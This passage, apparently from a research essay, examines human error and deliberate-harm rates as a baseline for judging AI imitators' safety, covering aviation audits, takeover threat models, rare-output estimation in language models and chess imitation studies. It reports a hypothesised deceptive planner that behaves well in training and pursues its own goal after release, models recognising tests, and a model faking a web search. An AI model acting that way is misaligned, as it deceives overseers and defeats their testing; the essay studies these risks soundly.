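|---|---|---|
| The driver lets the car drift | 1 in 1,000 | 10 million |
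| The driver fails to steer back in time | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| The road, the car and other drivers fail to prevent a death | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |

This driver makes errors at the engineers' usual rate and still kills someone only once in ten billion decisions.

The probability *p* belongs near the top of this tree, because a dangerous action counts even if something corrects it in time. If every drift in the example could kill, *p* is one in 1,000, ten million times the rate of fatal decisions. If most drifts would have been harmless even without correction, *p* is lower. Accident statistics therefore give only a lower limit on *p*, and only when they count accidents that begin with a human error.

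Multiplying average probabilities can be badly misleading, because the conditions that cause a slip often stop the person from noticing it. Suppose drivers are exhausted for 1% of their decisions, and that exhaustion makes them ten times as likely to drift and 100 times as likely to miss the drift. If the rested decisions in every million produce about one uncorrected drift, the exhausted ones produce about ten. Multiplying the average probability of drifting by the average probability of missing a drift would predict only about two in total, instead of eleven.

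This matters for another of ArthurB's objections, that Vance's figure includes drivers who are drunk, tired or texting, and that rested, attentive drivers do far better. Douglas_Knight replied that the average is the right comparison if machines replace all drivers, although the taxi drivers they replace first are probably sober. An imitator's safety record will also depend on whose driving it learned from.

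### How often people catch their errors

Another commenter, avturchin, recalled reading that pilots make an error about every six minutes but have time to notice and correct it. Direct observation gives a lower rate. In a line operations safety audit, a trained observer sits in the cockpit on normal flights and records errors, and pilots are guaranteed that they won't be punished for them. *On error management* reports an average of two errors per flight in audits of more than 3,500 flights. At the recent rate of one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, there is about one fatal accident for every 11 million errors of the kind observers record.

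In *Models of threat, error, and CRM in flight operations*, Helmreich, Klinect and Wilhelm (1999) compared three airlines. They called an error consequential if it led to another error or put the aircraft in a state that needlessly increased the risk, such as a badly aligned approach. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Airline | Errors per flight | Share that were consequential | Consequential errors per flight |
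|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.86 | 18% | 0.15 |
| B | 1.9 | 25% | 0.48 |
| C | 2.5 | 7% | 0.18 |

Crews at airline C made nearly three times as many errors as crews at airline A but had almost as few consequential ones. Ranking these airlines by error rate alone would misidentify the worst one.

Even consequential errors seldom end in an accident. *Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013) describes a larger archive of more than 20,000 observed flights. On 4% of them the approach was unstable, meaning that the aircraft was too fast or too slow, descending too steeply or off course shortly before landing. Crews abandoned the landing in only 3% of these cases, landed uneventfully in 87%, and landed long, short or well off the centreline in 10%. Those poor landings amount to about 4,000 per million flights, while IATA counted 1.32 accidents of all kinds per million flights in 2025. Much of the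 difference is presumably because runways are longer and wider than a good landing requires.

People are much worse at catching errors in some other settings. The Federal Railroad Administration (2024) analyzed radio conversations on American freight railways and found that 79% of exchanges contained at least one error and 95% of the errors went undetected. Speakers corrected their own errors in 45% of the detected cases, or about 2% of all errors. Most radio calls are not followed by a crash, so nearly all of these errors must have been harmless or something else must have prevented an accident.

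### What belongs to the person and what to the setting

The first branch of the event tree depends mostly on the person, though stress, bad labels and other performance shaping factors also affect it. The second depends on both the person and the setting, since a person can correct an error only if there is some sign of it and enough time to act. The third depends almost entirely on the setting.

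Science Serving Society's textbook describes driving as a closed-loop process, in which the driver steers, sees what happens and steers again. In an open-loop process, a person can't make corrections after the start. A deletion command is close to open-loop. The GitLab engineer reacted quickly enough to have corrected a drifting car, but too late to save the database, and the backups that should have limited the damage had already failed.

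Several people who replied to Vance attributed much of human reliability to the settings in which people act. RedMan pointed to a century of work by road and vehicle engineers, and dsj pointed to institutions that keep one person's error from becoming a catastrophe. According to romeostevensit, test drivers steered more precisely with joysticks than with steering wheels but crashed more, because a small slip of the hand could produce an extreme turn. Bucky argued that there is also a selection effect, because if people could not do these tasks reliably, the tasks would not exist or would be less demanding.

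In reply to a similar point about surgery, JBlack argued that if people are reliable only with the right training and procedures, and machines cannot use these, then people are still the more reliable choice. That is a fair defence of Vance's comparison, but it doesn't show that an imitator would be reliable in a different setting. As dadadarren put it, everyday jobs have evolved around human mistakes, so putting an AI system into an unchanged job risks causing problems.

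An exact imitator that works at human speed, in the same setting and with the same information, should have the same three probabilities as the driver. Steering back after a drift is part of what the driver does, so the imitator learns that too. Compounding errors in a learned policy are a separate problem. But suppose the imitator moves to a job where it has so little time that it misses one slip in ten, and where one missed slip in 100 causes an accident. Its slip rate is still 0.001, so its accident rate is 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a million, which is 10,000 times the driver's rate.

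Speed alone can have this effect. An administrator who types 200 commands in an eight-hour day leaves an average of more than two minutes between commands, during which an alarm may sound or a colleague may ask what is going on. If an agent runs the same 200 commands in two minutes, it will probably finish before the colleague arrives. A nightly backup also protects less, because it leaves up to a day's work exposed, which is 200 commands for the administrator but might be 20,000 for the agent. Software can use its speed to check the server's name before every deletion, but someone has to build that check, because an agent that imitates administrators won't learn it from their habits.

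### Slips, mistakes and broken rules

The GitLab deletion and the drifting car are both slips. In a mistake, the person carries out the plan correctly, but the plan is wrong. *Maintenance and inspection as risk factors in helicopter accidents* calls these "decision errors". In a violation, the person knowingly breaks a rule, usually to save time or trouble and without intending harm. *Human factor associations with safety events in radiation therapy* separates routine violations, which are habitual and which colleagues tolerate, from exceptional ones, which others neither commit nor condone.

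People usually want to undo a slip as soon as they notice it, but a mistake may look right to them until they see its consequences. People who commit a violation know what they have done and have decided to accept it. The second branch of the tree therefore protects much less against mistakes and violations than against slips, and a single error rate for all three hides this difference.

Violations are common even in closely supervised professions like flying. Werfelman reports at least one violation on 49% of the observed flights. The most frequent included going through a checklist from memory and failing to abandon a landing when the rules required it. Flights without violations had an average of 2.1 unintentional errors, flights with one had 3.9, and flights with two or more had 7.5. Breaking rules may cause some of those errors, but careless crews would also produce this pattern. The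 observers also had to infer intent, which would be even harder from a command log. If a crew missed the same call four or five times in one phase of flight, the observers recorded it as a single intentional violation.

ICAO's *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)* (2002), a manual from the United Nations aviation agency, explains how violations become routine. Staff find shortcuts around clumsy procedures or badly designed equipment, the shortcuts usually work, and eventually everyone regards them as normal and stops reporting them as incidents. In a set of demonstrations, such a shortcut would look like the way to do the job.

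Standard risk analyses tend to leave such decisions out. To fill the gap, Gertman, Blackman and colleagues (1992), in *INTENT*, listed twenty kinds of decision-based error in nuclear plants. They asked seven specialists to estimate how likely each was under the best and the worst conditions they could imagine. Some of the results:

| Error | Best conditions | Worst conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Circumventing a procedure, with potentially catastrophic consequences | 0.00006 | 0.075 |
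| Circumventing a procedure, with minor consequences | 0.00033 | 0.086 |
| Violating a procedure and reconfiguring equipment | 0.00055 | 0.083 |
| Checker tolerates a discrepancy | 0.0012 | 0.12 |
| Right diagnosis, wrong response | 0.0039 | 0.22 |
| Tolerating an out-of-range condition, with minor consequences | 0.01 | 0.36 |

The specialists thought the risk of a catastrophic result would make people less than a fifth as likely to circumvent a procedure under the best conditions, but would make almost no difference under the worst.

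For conditions in between, an analyst rates eleven performance shaping factors from 1 to 5 and combines them into a weighted score *x* between 100 and 500, where higher is better. With *L* and *U* as the lower and upper probabilities, the estimate *y* is given by

$$\ln y = \frac{\ln U + \ln L}{2} + \frac{\ln U - \ln L}{3.29}\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{500 - x}{400}\right)$$

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a fraction into a position on the normal bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A score of 300 gives zero, so *y* is then the geometric mean of the two limits. In the paper's example, staff at a badly run plant ignore the formulas in their procedures and make up their own. The limits are 0.0016 and 0.047, the score is 257, and the estimate is about 0.011. (The example takes its weights from the row for a different error, but the correct row changes the score only to 263 and gives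 nearly the same estimate.)

These numbers are expert opinion, and Gertman and colleagues ask analysts to use them carefully until field data can replace them. The numbers apply only once staff are in a situation that tempts or confuses them, which Gertman and colleagues believe is rare. To estimate *p*, an analyst would have to multiply the numbers by the probability of such a situation.

### Deliberate harm

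Some people intend the harm. Vance's figures put accidental gun deaths in the United States at about 500 a year, against ten billion rounds sold. The commenter gwern objected that guns look very safe in these figures only because the figures leave out suicides and homicides. Pilots have also killed their passengers by crashing airliners on purpose.

Vance replied that intentional murder "seems analogous to misalignment, not error". She added that pilot suicides are extremely rare, with eight in roughly a billion commercial flights over fifty years. Her count comes from Wikipedia, and she notes that some of the cases are ambiguous. Her number of flights is plausible, since it averages 20 million a year and airlines now operate nearly 40 million. If her figures are right, there was one pilot suicide per 125 million flights, making them about 22 times rarer than fatal accidents are today.

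Official accident statistics make the same distinction. IATA (2016) left two disasters out of its accident figures for 2015: the Germanwings crash, which it attributed to pilot suicide, and the loss of a Metrojet airliner to suspected terrorism. Those two killed 374 people, while the accidents it counted killed 136 people on board. Deliberate acts can therefore account for most of the deaths in a year even when they are a small fraction of the events.

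Vance also estimated a rate for suicide in general. She assumed a yearly rate, counted each waking minute as a decision, and got about one suicide per three billion decisions. Steven Weiss replied that people do not face that decision every minute, so the result again depends mostly on the choice of denominator.

Deliberate harm belongs in *p* for a system that copies pilots, because behavioural cloning takes no account of why anyone chose an action, and an action can be dangerous whatever its motive. Leaving it out makes sense for measuring how well pilots fly when they are trying to. Deliberate harm also defeats more of the safeguards in the event tree than an error does, because the person will not correct it and may disable other safeguards.

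But the rate of one deliberate crash in 125 million flights is an average over a few pilots who were a grave danger for some period and many others, nearly all of whom were no danger. What an imitator learns will depend on whether any of those few were among its demonstrators.

### How much risk industry accepts

In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former ExxonMobil engineer describes the risks that mature industries tolerate. In well-run American oil and gas companies, the highest risk managers routinely accept from a single source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death, about the same as the average American's yearly risk of dying in a car crash. NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a mission, but the actual failure rate of crewed launches is closer to 1 in 100. Airlines have one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights,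 a rate about 20,000 times lower than NASA's limit.

These limits are per year or per mission, so a rate per action has to be multiplied by the number of actions in that period. Suppose an AI agent causes a fatal accident once in ten billion commands, the same as Vance's rate for drivers. If it does one administrator's work, 50,000 commands a year, the yearly risk is 1 in 200,000, a twentieth of the refinery limit. A fleet of these agents running a billion commands a day would cause about 36 fatal accidents a year.

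Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how the accidents are distributed. If they happen one at a time at millions of separate sites, each site may be well within the limit, and societies tolerate large totals of this kind. For example, NHTSA counted 39,254 road deaths in the United States in 2024. If one error could harm everybody at once, the limit has to apply to the whole fleet, because the fleet is in effect a single site.

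For a harm on that scale, MIRI's engineer cites the physicist Arthur Compton, who decided during the Manhattan Project that he would leave if the chance of a nuclear bomb igniting the atmosphere was higher than three in a million. A year of the fleet's work would stay within that limit only if the chance of such a disaster per action were below about one in 120 quadrillion. Even a perfect record over all the miles Americans drive in a year could not confirm a rate that low.

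## Dangerous acts that never appear in the data

People have deleted the wrong database and deliberately crashed airliners, so analysts can at least try to estimate how often such acts happen. Nobody has ever gained control of all humanity and then let it die out, and Cohen and Hutter base their case for imitation on that fact.

An imitator that did this would be a poor copy of a person on both counts, and its training pushes it to become indistinguishable from one. Anyone who predicts extinction from imitators therefore needs to explain very carefully how the training fails. In their November 2025 paper in *AI Magazine*, Cohen and Hutter rebut six such explanations. In most of them, some part of the imitator takes over its behaviour to pursue that part's own goals.

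The claim covers only extinction, not lesser harms. People have defrauded customers and crashed airliners, so an accurate imitator could do the same. The claim also applies only to imitators. Cohen and Hutter think extinction could well result from long-term planning agents trained to be as competent as possible, and they want regulators to treat those agents separately. The argument therefore doesn't fully cover models that developers train further with reinforcement learning.

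### What a count of zero supports

Suppose an event has probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials. The chance that it never happens is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is large, a clean record would be surprising, and statisticians usually draw the line at a chance of 5%. The largest *p* on the right side of that line satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

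The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 3,000 trials without an event, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about one in 1,000. The true probability may be far lower, or zero.

A little over 100 billion people have ever lived, by the usual estimates, and none of them took over the world and let humanity die. By the rule of three, the chance that a person does so in a lifetime has an upper bound of about 3 in 100 billion. The fleet of AI agents from the earlier example does 20,000 years of an administrator's work each day, which is about 180,000 lifetimes of work a year if a lifetime includes 40 years of work. Applied to the fleet, the bound gives a yearly risk of at most about five in a million, close to the three in a million that Arthur Compton would accept for igniting the atmosphere.

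Nearly all of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived had no way to take over the world, so an estimate of how likely a person is to do it should count only those who could have. The fact that a medieval farmer didn't take over the world is little evidence of what he would have done with the means.

The leaders of nuclear-armed states have come closest to having the means to end civilisation. Perhaps 100 people have led such a state, and about 25 of them led the United States, the Soviet Union or Russia, which have had by far the largest arsenals. None of them used those arsenals to end civilisation.

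| Group | Approximate number, *n* | Upper bound, 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who has ever lived | 100 billion | 1 in 33 billion |
| Leaders of nuclear-armed states | 100 | 3% |
| Leaders of the two largest nuclear powers | 25 | 12% |
| People with total control over humanity | 0 | none |

Twenty-five cases cannot rule out that one American or Russian leader in eight would end civilisation. Few people would believe the rate is that high, but the reasons for doubting it come from what we know about leaders' motives and circumstances. The circumstances probably matter a good deal. A leader who wants a nuclear war needs officers who will obey, and has to expect retaliation. An AI system that ran the weapons itself might face neither obstacle.

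A selection effect also distorts any count of leaders who have caused human extinction. If one had, nobody would be alive to count, so survivors always count zero, whatever the risk was.

The small groups matter because an imitator may end up in situations that few humans have been in. It might run as a million copies, work a thousand times faster than its demonstrators, or hold the passwords to a country's power grid. Its training data will contain few or no examples of people in such positions, so it will have to extrapolate. Cohen and colleagues find a problem with penalizing an AI for distance from a human-like model, and a Bayesian imitator's uncertainty about what a human would do in a novel situation is central to that problem.

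### An ordinary person with sudden power

In April 2024, Vasco Grilo posted a link on the Effective Altruism Forum to Cohen and Hutter's paper. A commenter called Matthew agreed that imitators are probably safe but found the paper's reasoning weak. He argued that humans have never taken over the world because they have never been able to, and that there is "zero data" on what a person would do if they suddenly could.

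Another participant defended the paper, arguing that people with $10 million seldom want to take large risks to reach $10 trillion, roughly a tenth of the world's resources, when an index fund would keep their families comfortable. A good imitator would share this reluctance. The participant added that humans gain power gradually, so an AI that seized it overnight would be imitating them poorly. People also enjoy power partly because others praise them for it, and human extinction would prevent that praise.

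Matthew replied that people gain power slowly because they can't gain it faster, so we can't infer what they want from how slowly they gain it. He would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would take $10 trillion without broad consent, provided they could keep and spend it.

The two were partly arguing about different acts. Taking $10 trillion is very different from killing everyone, and both were fairly confident that most people would not want extinction. Matthew's objection mainly undermines the hope that an imitator with enormous power would leave other people free, which Cohen and Hutter never claimed. It also weakens one of their two arguments, because the absence of past takeovers is no longer strong evidence. Their other argument is that "very few" people would accept extinction, so the risk depends on how few. If one person in 10,000 would accept it, an invented figure, giving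 total power to an exact imitator of a random person would carry a risk more than 30 times Compton's limit.

Matthew himself thinks imitators are safe because they won't have godlike powers. He considers this a poor reason to rely on in the long run, because almost any AI system is safe if it is weak enough.

### Learning to plan with the wrong goal

So far we have assumed that the model imitates people exactly. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), David Krueger worries about what happens if it learns to plan differently from them. Human decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible model that learns to predict them should learn something like a planning process, though probably not exactly the right one. For example, a person might plan a few years ahead, while the model infers a planner with no time limit. Acquiring power could help such a planner reach almost any goal,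 so the model might seek power even though the person never did.

Krueger is tentative about this. He acknowledges that mistakes in the imitation may be harmless, and that designers could restrict the model to types of programs that don't plan.

Cohen and Hutter restate the worry as the claim that a learner that favours simple explanations may settle on "accomplish X optimally", because this is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would". They reply that the learner has to explain all of its data. Even if the humans happened to act optimally in a few contexts, a model that switched to perfect planning in those contexts and predicted human behaviour everywhere else would be more complicated than one that predicted human behaviour throughout. They add that no human has ever planned optimally in the sense that leads to world takeover, since even people who spend hours on the wording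 of a paper don't first seize the world's resources to make sure it comes out well.

A planner's time limit can still be hard to infer from a log. Someone restoring a server types much the same commands whether they care about the next hour or the next thousand years. The absence of takeovers in the log doesn't show the limit either, because a planner with unlimited ambition but no opportunity wouldn't attempt one. Cohen and Hutter have better evidence in ordinary human laziness. People take breaks, forget things and stop when a job is good enough, and a large, varied dataset will contain millions of examples. A narrow log of commands will contain fewer, and a half-trained neural network may have learned to plan before it has learned where humans stop.

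In another of the six arguments, Evan Hubinger and colleagues proposed in 2019 that a planner inside the model might deceive its developers by imitating people well during training, to avoid being changed by it, and then pursuing its own goal after release. Cohen and Hutter answer that during training this planner would only let the rest of the network predict the human, so further training should replace it with something simpler. They concede that their answer is not conclusive, since it depends on how engineers build the network. If they are wrong, a long record of good behaviour in tests would be poor evidence of how the model will behave after release.

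### Certifying a small rate by observation

Even without deception, testers need an enormous amount of data to show that something is rare. To bound the probability of a dangerous action at one in a million, a company needs about three million demonstrated commands, none of them dangerous. An administrator who types 50,000 commands a year would take 60 years to type that many. If one command is dangerous, the company needs about 4.7 million. To reach the fleet's required bound of three in a trillion, it would need a trillion commands with none dangerous, which would take one administrator 20 million years.

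A system can also be good enough and still fail the test. If its true failure rate is exactly one in a million, it has only a 5% chance of completing three million trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it needs a true failure rate of about one in 28 million.

The best-known calculation of this kind is for self-driving cars. American drivers killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles at the time of the study. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on that RAND Corporation study, reports that a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no deadlier. The figure follows from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

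Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes longer, because testers need to see about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means nearly nine billion miles. *Driving to Safety*, the RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, puts the distance needed to demonstrate safety at hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. It concludes that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

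Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made a similar argument in 1993 about software that lives depend on, such as flight controls. Designers of such systems may aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing this by testing takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Ten thousand machines running at once would still need 34 years. Butler and Finelli also considered having separate teams write several versions of a program and combining their outputs by vote. Voting is supposed to help because the versions fail independently, but they concluded that testing could not establish this independence.

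*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) lists further sources of uncertainty for these models, including the judge that decides whether an output is a failure, dependence between failures, and drift over time. A judge that misses half of all dangerous commands doubles the number of clean trials that testers need. Drift is worse because it can make old trials irrelevant.

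### Estimating rare outputs without waiting for them

Testers can run a model thousands of times on the same input, inspect its internal workings, and deliberately make it worse, none of which they can do with a human driver. Several groups have used these methods to estimate probabilities too small to observe directly.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), a paper from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, notes that a count of zero cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. One remedy is importance sampling, in which testers make the rare event common and then correct for the change. Suppose one request in a million contains an odd phrase, and the model fails on 30% of those requests and on no others. A tester who puts the phrase in half of all requests will see failures in about 15% of them. The phrase is 500,000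 times as common in the test as in normal use, so the tester divides 15% by 500,000 to get the normal failure rate, three in ten million.

Wu and Hilton tried this on small language models, estimating the chance of outputting particular single tokens whose true probabilities were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They limited each method to 65,536 runs of the model, too few for plain sampling to find anything in most cases, and used about four billion runs to obtain the true values. Importance sampling gave the best estimates. A second method also beat plain sampling. It recorded the model's internal activations, split each one into two parts and recombined the parts as if they were independent, turning 65,536 real samples into four billion artificial ones. Wu and Hilton remain interested in this second method because, unlike importance sampling, it can be used when searching for inputs that trigger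 the behaviour is hopeless. But their largest model had only four layers, and the inputs were strings of randomly chosen tokens.

Parulekar and Liu (2026) returned to the same setting in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They found that importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens, while the recombination method tended to overestimate. Their alternative divides a rare event into less rare steps. A one-in-a-million event might consist of six steps, each with a probability of one in ten given the step before. This method often performed best when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the recombination method could do better, which matters to anyone checking for catastrophes.

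Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied the stepwise idea to commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without access to their internals. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often the models would produce extremely long answers. The prompts came from an artificial distribution, and they warn against treating the results as rates in actual use.

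The choice of test inputs matters because failures cluster. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems. On one problem, about 82% of the failures by a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. A test set without that value would have made the model look several times more reliable on that problem than it was. Plain sampling needs about ten million trials to measure a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10%. Kim and colleagues cut the number of trials by a factor of up to 156 by concentrating on the inputs that caused failures.

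Slightly rewording a request can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to several models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it took its most likely answer, but to 74% at least once when each request was randomly sampled 10,000 times. The researchers then built unsafe versions of the models and used importance sampling to estimate the originals' behaviour, so 500 samples were enough to measure probabilities near one in 10,000. For one request to the model Phi-4, they estimated a harm probability of 5 × 10⁻¹². The worst of 25 innocent rewordings raised it to 0.0015. The lower figure is presumably very rough, but testing only the original wording would have badly understated the risk.

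In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, tried to predict how likely the worst of a set of untested requests would be to produce a harmful output. They estimated this probability for individual requests and looked at how the highest one grew with the number of requests. In their model, every tenfold increase in requests shrinks the exponent of the highest probability by the same proportion. For example, if the worst of 100 requests has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third. Shrinking it by another third gives 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about one in 460, for the worst of 10,000 requests, and a further third gives about one in 60 for the worst of 100,000.

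Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. Across all their misuse settings, they underestimated the worst request's risk 34% of the time. They assumed that later requests would come from the same distribution as the tested ones, and they made forecasts for at most a thousand times as many requests as they tested.

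OpenAI has tried to test models in conditions closer to real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that takes real ChatGPT conversations, removes the last reply and has an unreleased model write a new one. This also makes models less likely to recognise that they are being tested. When asked to judge, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of traditional test transcripts as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations and a similar share of the simulated ones.

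The misbehaviour rates that Williams and colleagues predicted were mostly within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. Their largest miss for GPT-5.4 was its use of the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search, for which they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2. They expected to detect new kinds of misbehaviour only above a rate of about 0.003%, the limit given by the rule of three for 100,000 conversations. A catastrophe that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. They also warn that old conversations may not reveal dangers from a model's new abilities or tools.

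An imitator with unprecedented power would present this difficulty. Wu and Hilton suggest a partial remedy. Testers could construct a distribution of inputs broad enough to give at least a tiny probability to anything the model might meet after release, then estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic. They would need to be able to recognise a catastrophe, but they wouldn't need to know what a human would do in each situation. However, researchers have so far made such estimates only for single tokens or single replies, and taking over the world would require a long series of actions.

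## Whether imitators copy human errors

Almost any large record of human work contains slips and mistakes, so researchers can test how these errors affect a model trained on it. They have no such records of a person taking over the world. The argument for imitation assumes that a model makes each error exactly as often as the people it imitates. Training pushes the model towards that rate, but errors can also cancel out, compound, or spread to behaviour that was never in the data.

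### Why training preserves the error rate

In the standby database example, a model trained on a log with one wrong deletion in 1,000 does best by giving that deletion a probability of 0.001. With any number of possible actions, the best probability for each one is its share of the log entries for that situation.

A "situation" here means everything the model receives as input. Suppose administrators slip once in 200 commands at night and once in 2,000 by day, and enter half their commands at night. If the log includes the time, the best model reproduces both rates. If it doesn't, the best model slips about once in 360 commands at any hour, which is more often than the administrators do by day and less often than they do at night.

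Real logs are also finite. If the true error rate is one in 1,000, a log of 1,000 occasions has a 37% chance of containing no slips and a 26% chance of containing two or more. Few situations repeat exactly, so a neural network has to pool similar ones, and its estimate of the error rate depends on which ones it pools.

Training only weakly corrects errors in small probabilities. If the true rate is 0.001 and the model gives 0.002, its average penalty rises by about 0.0003 nats per decision. At that rate, about 10,000 similar decisions provide 3 nats of evidence for the true rate, or odds of about 20 to 1. An imitator can therefore be accurate about the rates of common errors but overestimate or underestimate the rates of rare ones by a large factor.

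### Chess players and their blunders

The best measurements come from chess. Websites record millions of human moves along with the exact position each was played from, and a strong chess program can estimate how bad each move was.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, trained nine versions of a model called Maia to predict human chess moves, each on 12 million games by players in one skill band. Each version was most accurate for players in or near its own band, and at its best predicted about 51% to 53% of moves. Weakening an ordinary chess engine does not make it err as people do. Versions of Stockfish that could search only a limited number of moves ahead matched human moves 33% to 41% of the time, and they matched strong players better than weak ones.

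Maia was also better at predicting blunders, defined as moves that cut the player's chance of winning by at least ten percentage points, than Leela, an engine that learns by playing against itself. Maia's successor, *Maia-2* (2024), gave more probability to the moves people had played, and the gain was clearest for errors and blunders. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the third generation, which predicts 57.1% of moves, against 52.0% for Maia-2. Even a perfect imitator would score well below 100% on this test, because people choose different moves in the same position.

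Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, directly measured whether models blunder as often as people do, which accuracy doesn't show. The Maia models were trained without moves that players made with less than 30 seconds on the clock, which is when people play worst. Dziwniel and Lu kept those moves and trained two nearly identical models, one with the clock as an input and one without. They then sampled moves from each model according to the probabilities it had learned. The table gives the blunder rates in positions where the human player had less than 5% of the starting time left.

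| Player | Blunder rate |
|---|---|
| Humans | 11.6% |
| Imitator with the real clock | 11.4% |
| Imitator without a clock | 9.5% |
| Imitator with the clock set to show plenty of time | 9.0% |

The imitator with the clock copied the human error rate almost exactly. The one without it made the averaging error described above, playing worse than people with plenty of time and better than people in a hurry. Because the last row uses the same positions as the second, the drop from 11.4% to 9.0% must come from the clock and recent pace of play that the researchers gave the model.

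Chess websites record the clock, which is a performance shaping factor. Command logs seldom record factors such as stress, fatigue or interruptions, so an AI that imitates administrators will probably resemble the chess model without a clock. Its average error rate may be about right, but some of its errors would fall on quiet nights when a person would have made none. The chess blunders also happen on roughly one move in nine, so the close match with human players is weak evidence about errors that happen once in 100,000 moves.

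### Bugs in old code

Language models' training data includes programmers' errors, often along with the later corrections. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 546 historical bugs from open-source Java projects. They gave each model the code before each faulty line and had it write the next line. In one case, GPT-3.5 repeated a programmer's mistake of typing `p1` instead of `p2`, names that differ by one digit, as GitLab's hostnames did.

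On average, a model wrote 151 lines that matched or resembled the correction and 149 that matched or resembled the bug. The rest resembled neither. About 40% of all the buggy lines were identical to the historical bug, according to the paper's table of results (its abstract says 44%). The share was 83% for GPT-4o, which reproduced the exact bug 152 times and the exact correction 151 times. We would expect similar counts from a faithful imitator if its training data contained both versions about equally often.

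Every test came from a place where a programmer had already made a mistake, so the even split isn't a general error rate. These places may simply be hard to get right. GPT-4 wrote exactly the right line in 12% of them, compared with 30% for ordinary lines of the same kinds. Some of the matching bugs may therefore be new mistakes that match the old ones by chance, especially when the line is short. The rates are probably also out of date, because the newest of the seven models, GPT-4o, dates from 2024.

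### How low temperature removes errors

An imitator doesn't have to act at the frequencies it has learned. Most language models have a setting called temperature, written τ, which changes the probabilities before the system draws from them:

$$p_\tau(a) = \frac{p(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b p(b)^{1/\tau}}$$

A temperature (τ) of 1 leaves the system's action probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the likelier actions, and as τ approaches zero the system always takes the likeliest one, which is called greedy decoding. With only two possible actions, a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, so a slip with odds of 1 to 999 becomes one with odds of 1 to 998,001, or about one in a million.

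| Share of demonstrations with the error | Error rate at τ = 1 | At τ = 0.5 | At τ = 0.1 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0001% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 10% | 1.2% | 0.00000003% | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 31% | 1.7% | 0 |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | 100% |

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used this effect to train chess models that outplayed everyone in their training data. They first proved that a model cannot outperform the best expert at temperature 1 in their setting, where every expert is equally likely to have supplied any given example. The ideal imitator then averages the experts' behavior, so its expected score is the average of theirs and cannot exceed the best expert's. Low temperature works like a majority vote, favoring the move that most experts prefer over errors that only a few make.

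Researchers trained three models on Lichess games, one using players rated up to 1000, one up to 1300 and one up to 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models played at a rating of around 1500, while the third did not exceed its limit. Most of the improvement from lowering the temperature came from a few positions in which the model would otherwise have risked a serious blunder. In a sample of games by the weakest model, the average chance of winning rose only from 37.8% to 40.0%, but in some positions it rose by more than five points.

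Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because its demonstrators were too similar. They found that the moves in its training games varied less than those in the other two models' games. A player rated 1000 may play much like one rated 1500 who makes extra random errors. But players rated 1500 lack knowledge that stronger players have, and voting among them can't supply it.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the idea on invented facts, where they could control the errors. They simulated 100 experts who each knew a random 20% of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. A language model trained on the experts' statements answered more than 80% of questions correctly with greedy decoding, but only about 20% at temperature 1. For a typical fact, about 20 experts gave the right answer and the other 80 gave many different wrong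 ones, so the right answer was the most common.

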